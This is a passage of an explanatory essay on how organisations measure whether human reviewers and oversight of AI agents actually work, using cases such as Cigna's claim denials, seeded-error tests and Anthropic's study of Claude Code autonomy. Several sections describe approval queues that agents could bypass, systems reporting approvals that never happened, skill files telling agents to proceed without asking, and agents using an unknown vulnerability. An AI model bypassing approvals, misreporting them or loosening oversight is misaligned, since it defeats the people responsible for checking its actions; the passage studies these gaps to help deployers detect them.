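Erik Hollnagel and other safety researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, which is how managers and designers think people do a job, from *work as done*, which is how people actually do it. The two can differ without anyone misbehaving. No procedure fits every situation, so people adapt procedures, and their changes usually keep the work going. Managers who see good results have no reason to change their picture of the work. The British recruiters fit this description, since they had told hiring managers to consider every candidate and didn't see them only glancing at those marked red.

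The Australian officials, however, followed their instructions when they decided whether there was an excuse and recorded the result. DEWR's lawyers wrongly believed the process could accommodate the new discretion, while its policy team understood the process but misunderstood the law. A manager who sat beside an official all day would have seen the procedure working as designed, and would have found the mistake only by comparing the procedure with the amended law.

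The agencies have since tried to assign someone to make this comparison. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), Simon Duggan, now the Secretary of DEWR, describes a new protocol between DEWR and Services Australia that sets out what each must do when legislation changes. He says that cancellations for repeated failures will stay paused until the agencies have added safeguards, including human involvement in key decisions. He expects cancellations to resume in early 2027.

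The protocol directly addresses the lack of clear responsibility, but it also describes work as imagined, as does a rule that an official must consider each person's circumstances before cancelling a payment. Officials with too many cases may treat this new step the way the claims handler treats the batch button.

On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed cancellations under the provision that had affected the 45 people. The Antipoverty Centre and four other organisations in DEWR's reference group said that DEWR had not adequately shown how its processes would prevent unlawful decisions. They want the government to abolish the scheme, so they would probably have objected to any resumption. But as members of the group they have seen the repairs more closely than most outsiders.

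### From the model's developer to the board

DEWR and Services Australia belong to the same government and could ask each other for documents. When a company buys an AI agent, information about the agent has to pass between separate companies. One may develop the model, another may build it into a product, and a third may use the product under a board that has never seen it. The table shows what each would typically know about an agent like the one in the refund shop.

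| | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model performs in tests, and some records of its use | Whether a customer's staff check what the model does |
| Vendor | The agent's instructions, and when it refers a case to a person | Whether that person reads the case, or why a new version of the model behaves differently |
| Deployer's engineers | The permissions they gave the agent | What the vendor has changed inside the product |
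| Deployer's front-line staff | The cases that reach them | The cases that the agent settles alone |
| Deployer's managers | The policy, monthly totals and complaints | What staff do before they click "approve" |
| Board | Summaries and the register of AI systems | Whatever the summaries and register leave out |

Contracts and privacy rules create some of these limits. A developer may have promised not to read its customers' data, and a vendor may treat its instructions to the model as a trade secret. Both can have good reasons, so the deployer can't remove every limit by demanding more openness.

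Suppose the refund shop's agent used to refer 900 refunds a month to staff. The developer then releases a new version of the model that is better at resolving unclear cases. The vendor tests it, finds that it makes fewer mistakes and lets it handle more cases alone. The release note lists "fewer unnecessary referrals". The shop's staff now receive 300 refunds a month and examine each one properly. They assume that fewer customers are making difficult claims. The managers see that complaints haven't risen, and the board still reads in its quarterly report that staff review difficult refunds.

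The release note and the quarterly report may both be accurate, but the agent now settles 600 more refunds a month without referring them to a person, and nobody at the shop has decided that it should. The vendor knows its threshold changed but assumes the shop has read the note and adjusted its checks. The staff know their queue is shorter but can't see the refunds that no longer reach it. A manager could have found the change by comparing the number of referrals before and after the update, if someone had asked for that figure.

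The same chain can hide human work, as it did from the property company and, to some extent, from Presto when it relied on its first supplier.

Anthropic's misunderstanding with its evaluation partner and the omissions from public registers of AI systems also partly fit this account. But these examples don't show how often information fails to pass within or between organisations, because nobody investigates the many times it gets through.

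If scattered information is a major cause of autonomy gaps, the gaps should be most common where a system passes between teams or companies, and should often appear soon after a change, such as a software update or a new law. They should be rarer in a small firm where one person sets up the agent, reads its output and answers for it. If such firms misjudged their agents' autonomy as often as large ones, incentives and inattention would be more likely explanations.

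## Testing whether human review changes decisions

A deployer can check whether its reviewers improve decisions without first knowing why organisations misjudge their AI's autonomy. The table lists five measures, from weakest evidence to strongest.

| Measure | Formula | How staff could improve the figure without reviewing better |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | total review time ÷ cases reviewed | Leave each case on the screen before clicking |
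| Files opened | cases whose file the reviewer opened ÷ cases reviewed | Open every file and close it at once |
| Override rate | recommendations the reviewer changed ÷ recommendations reviewed | Change a few cases where it hardly matters |
| Detection rate in a seeded-error test | planted errors the reviewer caught ÷ planted errors | Reject anything doubtful, or learn to recognise the planted cases |
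| Influence of the recommendation | agreement rate when reviewers see it − agreement rate when they don't | Take extra care when the recommendation is missing |

Many organisations could calculate the first three from logs they already keep. Planting errors or hiding recommendations takes more work, because someone has to design an experiment.

### Reviews that took 1.2 seconds

The best-known figure for time per case is 1.2 seconds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent that long, on average, on each of the more than 300,000 payment claims they denied over two months of 2022. Software checked the procedure on each claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and doctors signed the denials for mismatches in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took 10 seconds.

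At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would have taken the doctors about 100 hours in total. Internal records also listed how many claims each doctor handled, which provides a separate check on the 1.2-second figure. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday, each denial would have taken less than 10 seconds on average.

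Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It says its PxDx process only matches codes, involves no algorithms or AI, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It also says that nobody is refused care, because the review happens after treatment, and that 94% of the claims are paid automatically. But the dispute is about the other 6%, which Cigna says its medical directors do review.

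Cigna's managers probably knew how little human review their system's denials received. Alan Muney, whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that the denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that", and the company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared cases. Customers were more likely to be mistaken, because their plans said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

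Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed some of their claims in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) and found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx, but it let part of the case proceed. The judge rejected Cigna's reading of its plans, under which an algorithm could make the decision as long as a medical director "pushes the button". He reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the software. A judge has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations at that stage, so he did not decide whether the 1.2-second figure was accurate.

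Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and a similar class action was under way in Connecticut, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the proposed timetable, the two sides will still be arguing in March 2027 about whether the California case can be a class action.

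A very short time on a case can rule out a real review, but a long time doesn't prove that one took place, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. An average of one minute per file could mean a minute on each of 100 files, or 20 minutes on each of five files and no time on the other 95. A deployer therefore learns more by counting the cases that took less than some minimum, which it could set by timing a careful colleague.

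### Opening the file

Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna's doctors saw no patient records when they signed these denials. Records can change the outcome even if, as Cigna could argue, its rule depends only on the codes. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for one patient, Nick van Terheyden. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor then reviewed the records and found the test justified. The second Cigna doctor had apparently consulted the records too, so opening them was not enough to correct the mistake.

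Reading the evidence can even make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

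The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so the questions in the second group may have been harder. But the physicians had rated the sources in all 48 cases, so a log of files opened would have shown that they opened the sources every time.

### Why the override rate fails

Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 2% of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides those 200 and nothing else. Another reviewer overrides 200 recommendations at random, and we would expect only four of them to be wrong. This reviewer misses the other 196 errors and creates 196 new ones by overturning correct recommendations, which makes 392 wrong decisions, nearly twice as many as with no review. Both reviewers have an override rate of 2%.

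The general formula is:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* is the detection rate (the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides) and *f* is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Even a deployer that knows *e* has one equation with two unknowns, *d* and *f*. It needs both to find out whether the review helps, because the share of final decisions that are wrong is *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

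A manager who expects a 2% override rate because the system is wrong 2% of the time could see that rate even if review doesn't reduce errors. When the two rates are equal, every error the reviewer misses is matched by a correct recommendation they overturn. The final error rate is therefore 2*e* × (1 − *d*), where *e* is the system's error rate and *d* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer catches more than half of them, and catching exactly half leaves the error rate at 2%.

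The override rate is still useful alongside an audit, because the share of errors that reviewers catch can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If an audit finds that 5% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 1%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors.

### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test measures the detection rate directly. Suppose the lender with 10,000 applications a month plants 200 cases with recommendations it knows are wrong, and its reviewers catch 40. The detection rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%. This interval allows only for chance variation. It should be somewhat wider if a few reviewers handled all the cases, since one careless person could then affect many of the results.

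The lender can use this rate to estimate how many real errors get through. If an audit finds that 2% of recommendations are wrong, a month's applications contain about 200 errors. Reviewers who catch 20% of them let about 160 pass, or between 148 and 170 at the ends of the interval.

A lender without an audit can estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss from the number they catch. If they correctly overturn 50 recommendations in a month, and this is 20% of the errors, there were 50 ÷ 0.2 = 250 errors, and the reviewers missed 200. This estimate is much less certain, with a range of about 140 to 280, and someone has to confirm that the 50 changes were right. Both methods assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

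Without planted errors, a deployer would often have too few AI mistakes to score its reviewers on. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted pathology in which the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. At that rate, a deployer would need nearly 8,800 readings to find 200 natural errors. For an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases, it would need 200,000.

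The number of planted errors a test needs depends mainly on how precise the result must be. For a margin of error *m*, it is roughly 3.84 × *d* × (1 − *d*) ÷ *m*², where *d* is the detection rate. A margin of five percentage points requires about 250 planted errors if the detection rate is near 20%, and about 385 if it is near 50%. When errors are so dangerous that reviewers must catch almost all of them, reviewers would have to catch about 300 in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%.

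These numbers apply to each kind of error separately. Reviewers might notice nearly every missing signature but hardly any forged payslips, and the lender would learn little about either from an average of the two.

People are also less likely to notice errors they seldom see. If the lender plants 200 examples of a one-in-1,000 error among 10,000 applications, that error becomes about 21 times as common as usual, and reviewers may catch a larger share of them in the test than they ordinarily would. If the lender planted them only as often as they occur naturally, it would need 20 months to plant 200.

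A reviewer who overturned every recommendation would catch all 200 planted errors, so the test also needs some correct recommendations to measure how much damage the reviewer does by overturning them.

### Guns and bombs that exist only on the screen

Airport security has the longest-running large programme of this kind among the examples here. *Threat image projection* adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. When a security officer flags a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. QinetiQ has supported the UK's regulated programme for cabin baggage for over 20 years, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. The EU requires extra training for officers who score below a threshold.

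In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many projections it takes before an officer's score reflects ability more than luck. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers. When the images were hard enough, about 100 projections per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the officer, and reaching that level took 214 projections on average.

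The researchers also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who did better on the projections also did better in these tests, which is good evidence that planted errors measure a real skill. But officers found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the projections. An airport that treated its projection scores as its real detection rate would overestimate how many weapons its staff find.

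Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) investigated one possible reason in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. About one projected image in six looks artificial, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In an experiment with 83 officers, this made some threats easier to find, but the researchers estimate that it raises the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. Bags with little in them had a much larger effect. When the researchers left out projections onto these bags, which a smuggler would presumably avoid, the detection rate was about 10 points lower.

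The lender could easily make the same mistake by planting errors that are too obvious. If its reviewers' true detection rate were 10% instead of 20%, they would miss 180 of the 200 real errors.

The airport officers searched the images themselves, with no automated explosive detection to advise them, so their scores don't measure how well people notice a machine's mistakes.

### Planting errors in medical advice

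Medical researchers have tested human review by planting errors in the advice doctors receive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

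More experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms for which the system deliberately gave a wrong suggestion. They might have misread some of those mammograms without any suggestion. The system was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the results don't show how often radiologists would miss errors from a system in clinical use.

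A more recent randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. As NEJM Clinician describes it, they worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the advice for one group, and that group scored significantly lower, although only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The course evidently did not make physicians immune to bad advice, but it may still have helped. The trial could not test this because it had no untrained group for comparison.

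### Hiding or changing the recommendation

To tell whether a recommendation influences reviewers or they would have agreed with it anyway, a deployer can hide it from them in a random share of cases while still recording it.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who decided whether to require cash bail from people who had been arrested. A risk-assessment tool made a recommendation in each case. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when it was hidden and 75.5% when it was visible. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (95% interval about 1.7 to 9.5).

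In most of the cases where the judge's decision matched the tool's visible recommendation, the judge would have made the same decision without seeing it, but someone who had only the cases with a visible recommendation might have thought that the tool was effectively deciding three-quarters of them. This result is some of the best evidence that a person who receives an algorithm's advice can still be making the decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and found that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But judges decide cases as their profession, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how a claims handler with a quota would act.

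The experiment also compared the quality of the decisions, which is harder to measure. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done after an unconditional release. A lender has the same problem with applicants it rejects. Because Ben-Michael and colleagues had hidden the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, they could estimate how much the judge's error rate differed with and without it, though not either rate alone. They found that the tool did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The tool's own recommendations tended to be worse than the judge's decisions, partly because it recommended cash bail too often.

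Organisations can get a similar comparison more cheaply, though less realistically, by asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's, as in the experiments on automation bias. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% after seeing the AI's answer. They corrected 110 mistakes and abandoned 23 right answers.

Hiding recommendations case by case can also mislead if reviewers' habits change over time. Suppose the lender's reviewers have relied on the system for a year and are out of practice. They may decide badly when the recommendation is missing, which would make the system look more helpful than it would in a comparison with people who had never used it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reports that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with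 changes in behaviour over repeated use.

One proposed design assigns reviewers, rather than cases, at random. Some reviewers would always see the AI's recommendations, some would never see them, and others would start or stop at different times. By comparing the groups, researchers could separate the effect of first seeing a recommendation from the effects of getting used to the system and of losing it. The design needs many reviewers, so it could work at a bank with hundreds but not at a small lender with three.

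The most direct way to test who is deciding is to change the recommendation. The lender could take 400 closed applications, show "reject" on a random half and "approve" on the rest, and ask reviewers to decide them all. Suppose they reject 85% of the first half and 15% of the second. Changing the recommendation then changes the decision in about 70% of cases, assuming that nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the screen suggests. A result of 100% would mean that the software makes all the decisions. Zero would mean that it has no influence, but the reviewers might still be deciding badly by ignoring a system that is usually right.

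### What the tests cost

A planted error that gets past a reviewer must not take effect. Airports can easily ensure this because the projected gun exists only on the screen and the officer has to examine the image again without it. A lender would need invented applicants or closed cases, and a block on the final decision that doesn't depend on the reviewer. If it used a live application and the block failed, someone would lose a loan because of the test. The lender would also have to keep the planted cases out of any data it used to retrain the system.

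Hiding recommendations can also harm applicants, who will on average get worse decisions if the system is better than the reviewers. Using closed cases avoids this, but reviewers who recognise them may take less care because their answers won't affect anyone, or more care because they realise someone is testing them.

The tests also use up reviewers' time. At five minutes each, 200 planted applications would take nearly 17 hours, and real applicants would wait longer.

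Staff have reason to worry about how managers will use the results. Cigna's scorecards tracked how fast its doctors cleared cases, and some airports reward or penalise officers for their projection scores. If the airport's figures applied to a lender, a reviewer who saw 10 planted errors a month would need about 21 months to reach the 214 required for a reasonably fair individual score. A manager who disciplined people after the first month would mostly be punishing them for bad luck. One month of results from 20 such reviewers would be enough for a useful estimate of the group's performance. Anthropic's test of Claude Code gave each tester only one dangerous command, so it too could assess the group but not any individual.

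Reviewers may also learn to spot the test. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, and they couldn't tell whether officers had become better at finding threats or had become familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Officers can also wrongly assume that a bag is safe once they get immediate feedback that it contains no projected threat. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests alongside the projections. A lender could similarly submit a few test applications through its ordinary website.

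Finally, the organisation may not want the result. A measured detection rate of 20%, like a New York bias audit, would be a written record that a rejected applicant's lawyer might ask to see.

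## Measuring what agents can reach and what they do unattended

Tests of human reviewers cover only the cases that reach a reviewer. When an agent acts without asking for approval, its deployer has to measure instead what the agent can access, how much it does before a person next steps in, and how long a mistake would go unnoticed.

Many organisations couldn't say what their agents can reach or what they do unattended. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% claimed visibility into how their AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. So at least 35% claimed visibility without having a full record. Some products don't provide a full record. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agents, found that 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only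 a notice when users hit a rate limit. Six showed summaries of the agent's reasoning without detailed traces of its tool use.

### Permissions held and permissions used

A simple measure of excess reach is the share of its permissions that an agent never uses:

unused share = (permissions held − permissions used) ÷ permissions held

If the refund shop's agent holds 20 permissions and used four of them last quarter, its unused share is 80%. In the cloud analysis that *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites, the unused share was 99%. People compared granted and used permissions before AI agents existed. *Ajar* (2026) describes Stowaway, a 2011 tool that compared the permissions an application requested with the calls it made.

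This measure counts a permission as justified once the agent has used it. The refund agent issues thousands of small refunds a month, so its refund permission counts as used, even though the same permission would allow a refund of £5,000. The managers should probably worry most about the large refunds the agent could issue but hasn't, which don't appear in any log of past refunds.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers should limit an agent's access at five levels, which the shop could check separately:

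| Level | What the shop would check |
|---|---|
| Tools | Can the agent see the tool that edits customer accounts? |
| Invocation | Can it issue a refund when no customer has asked for one? |
| Arguments | Can it enter £5,000, or somebody else's account number? |
| Data returned | Does looking up one order also return the customer's whole purchase history? |
| Delegation | Can it start a second agent with wider access than the job needs? |

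An organisation can underestimate an agent's reach if it considers each permission separately. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access, or may be able to influence another agent that can read the data.

Automated checks can also err in the other direction, by overcounting. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A first pass found possible excess privilege in 8,328 of them, and validation confirmed it in 6,590, just under 10% of all the skills examined. The first pass alone would have overstated the number by about a quarter.

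### Testing whether a barrier holds

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an approval queue that its author built to hold decisions an agent had no permission to make. An audit found ways around the queue, although its design looked cautious. The system could report that approval existed even when an action had bypassed the person meant to give it.

A deployer can look for such paths by attempting what the agent supposedly can't do. Suppose the shop's managers believe the payment system blocks any refund over £50. An engineer could create a dummy customer, use the agent's credentials to request a £51 refund, and record whether the payment system blocked it. The engineer should send the request directly, because a well-behaved agent might decline to make it, and that could be mistaken for a block by the payment system. The shop should repeat the test after each update.

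A failed attempt rules out only the route the engineer tried, so this kind of test would have revealed Anthropic's open connection but not the unknown vulnerability that OpenAI's agents used.

Approval records need testing too. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites Wang's taxonomy of six ways the software around a model can execute something other than what a person approved. A deployer could check for this by comparing each approved command with the one that ran.

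### Scoring an agent from its code

Inspecting code costs less than running tests, and it avoids the risk of running an agent that might do damage. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* tried it on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Three researchers scored each application at one of three levels on five attributes. The lowest and highest levels were:

| Attribute | Least autonomous | Most autonomous |
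|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and to the machine it runs on |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No limit on interactions |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

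Eight of the ten applications could run any code, and seven scored as never consulting the user. All ten had some logging, though the paper notes that logs may help developers but give users little information.

The researchers agreed reasonably well overall (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but their agreement on actions was only 0.30. Developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks, so the AutoGen settings don't show everything an application can do.

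Settings for human involvement can also be misleading. An AutoGen agent set to "always" asks a person for input after every step, but it may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. An inspector who checked only the first setting would record that a person was consulted at every step, even if nobody was there to respond.

A single score can also hide differences within an application. The paper describes Dream Team and GraphRAG as each having one sub-agent that involves a person and others that do not. Yet it scores Dream Team as never consulting the user and GraphRAG as always doing so.

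Inspectors should read an agent's instructions as well as its code, because some approval steps exist only as instructions. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, analysed 1.53 million English-language skill files from public repositories. About one in 17 contained a line that loosens human oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without asking, and 70% of those lines applied unconditionally. Among the lines they labelled by hand, instructions that tighten oversight were nearly three times as common as those that loosen it. The study counted published files, so it doesn't show how many working agents load them.

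Few developers seem to write down limits on their agents. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* reports Madatha's indicative finding, from 10,008 repositories, that fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declare permission boundaries. Some agents whose files declare none may still have limits that an administrator set elsewhere.

Inspecting an agent before deployment is most useful for identifying what nobody will be able to check afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a scan that finds an email tool with no structured logging and a customer-record query with no approval step. The missing log would make it harder to establish whether the agent had broken a rule, though neither finding proves that it will break one.

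### Anthropic's study of tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study of what agents do in use combined two sources of data. The first was its public API, which thousands of customers use. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into one agent's session, so it analysed a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls. The second was its own product, Claude Code, which provides complete sessions, but people use it overwhelmingly for software work.

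In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and intervening.

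This is plausible, but the figures may have other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. People who complete 750 sessions may have been keener to delegate from the start. Users also interrupted Claude for reasons other than to correct it. In 32% of interruptions they were supplying missing technical context or correcting Claude, but in 17% they stopped it because it was slow, hanging or doing too much.

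Claude also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments.

In the API data, 73% of tool calls showed some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. People were less involved in the work where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Anthropic suggests this could be because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

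Claude made these classifications because privacy rules kept researchers from reading the underlying data. When Anthropic checked the method by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Some transcripts contained text from people who weren't steering the agent. The refund agent's transcripts would have the same problem, since customers write to it.

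True human involvement could also be higher than 73%, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see. The 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement visible around each call.

About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic couldn't tell how many of the actions in its data were real, and it believes many of the riskiest were security tests.

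### Do users hold their agents back?

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Part of its evidence is that the 99.9th-percentile turn length in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth, but Anthropic would have expected a jump with each new model if capability alone were responsible. Among the company's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

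These results are good evidence that autonomy depends on more than the model, but weaker evidence that users are too cautious. Anthropic released new models during those months, so its staff may have intervened less because Claude had improved. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled, which suggests the measure depends partly on who uses the product.

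METR's five-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't settle the question either, because it measures how long the tasks take humans, and a model might finish five hours of human work in 40 minutes. The model completes tasks of that length only half the time, so a user who can't easily check the result may be right not to delegate them.

The companies that make this argument sell the models. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that both OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promote a similar narrative. The argument is probably strongest for software, where users can run tests and undo most changes.

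### What the newer figures count

Anthropic's February figures predate the change in August that made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. On 22 October Anthropic said that most of its Claude apps would make the same change the next week. A count of actions taken without human approval would have jumped after each change, even if users watched their agents as closely as before.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured who made decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, with about five in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. The study excluded non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. Agents presumably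 work with the least supervision in those sessions.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human labour by mid-August. Even if every researcher had watched one agent full-time, they could have seen less than a third of that work as it happened. OpenAI also found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention.

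A November update reported how often agents succeed alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of the share of tasks completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the increase may not be due only to improvement in the agents' ability.

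These figures combine autonomy with success. An agent that works alone for hours and fails doesn't count as an unaided success, although it exercised as much autonomy as one that succeeded. The 46% therefore doesn't show how much work OpenAI's agents do unattended.

### Measures for an ordinary deployer

The refund shop could calculate most of the following from its agent's logs:

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
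|---|---|---|
| Unattended time | Time from one human input to the next | A faster agent does more in the same time |
| Unattended actions | Tool calls ÷ human inputs | A lookup counts as much as a payment |
| Tasks without approval | Tasks completed with no approval ÷ tasks completed | People may have approved the other tasks without reading |
| Irreversible share | Irreversible actions that nobody checked first ÷ all actions | Many harmless actions make it look small |
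| Detection lag | Time of discovery − time of action | Incidents that nobody has found don't count |

The shop has to decide what counts as human input. It should exclude customers' messages, and probably also approvals that are only a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) doesn't count such approvals as evidence of lower autonomy.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) extends approval counting by measuring the share of tasks that an agent completes with no more than *k* human approvals. If the shop's agent settles 60 of 100 claims with no approval and another 25 with one, its score is 60% at *k* = 0 and 85% at *k* = 1. The calculation assumes that a person would approve every request on a successful task, so it measures how often the agent needs approval but not how well people check its requests.

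If the agent works alone until something goes wrong, the shop should also measure the handover to a person. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests recording how long the person takes to acknowledge an alert, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. At 4,000 refunds a month, the shop's agent would pay about 33 more refunds during a six-hour delay.

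The share of actions that are irreversible deserves particular attention because people cannot supervise everything an agent does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expects that people will be unable to approve each action as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences. It recommends placing human checkpoints according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing them if the agent proves reliable. The shop might let its agent send routine replies without approval but require a person to check any change to a customer's bank details.

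### When averages mislead

Suppose one deployment makes 9,000 tool calls, all supervised, and 100 others make 10 unsupervised calls each. Of the 10,000 calls, 90% are supervised, but only one of the 101 deployments, or about 1%, has any supervision. The 90% is the right figure for how much agent activity people oversee, and the 1% is the right figure for how many deployments have any oversight.

Anthropic's 73% is a share of calls rather than deployments, and the company acknowledges that its sample overrepresents deployments that make many calls in sequence. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. If coding agents are supervised more than most, the typical deployment is supervised less than the 73% suggests.

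An average can also change when supervision doesn't. If the API handled only the simplest and most complex tasks, with humans involved in 87% and 67% of calls respectively, an even split between the two would give an average of 77%. If complex tasks grew to 80% of calls, the average would fall to 71%, even though people supervised each kind of task as closely as before.

Rare actions are the easiest to miss in a percentage. If an agent checks a balance 999 times and then empties the account, only 0.1% of its actions are irreversible. A deployer should therefore list its agents' unsupervised irreversible actions individually, or at least by deployment, instead of relying on the percentage.

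### How soon anyone would notice

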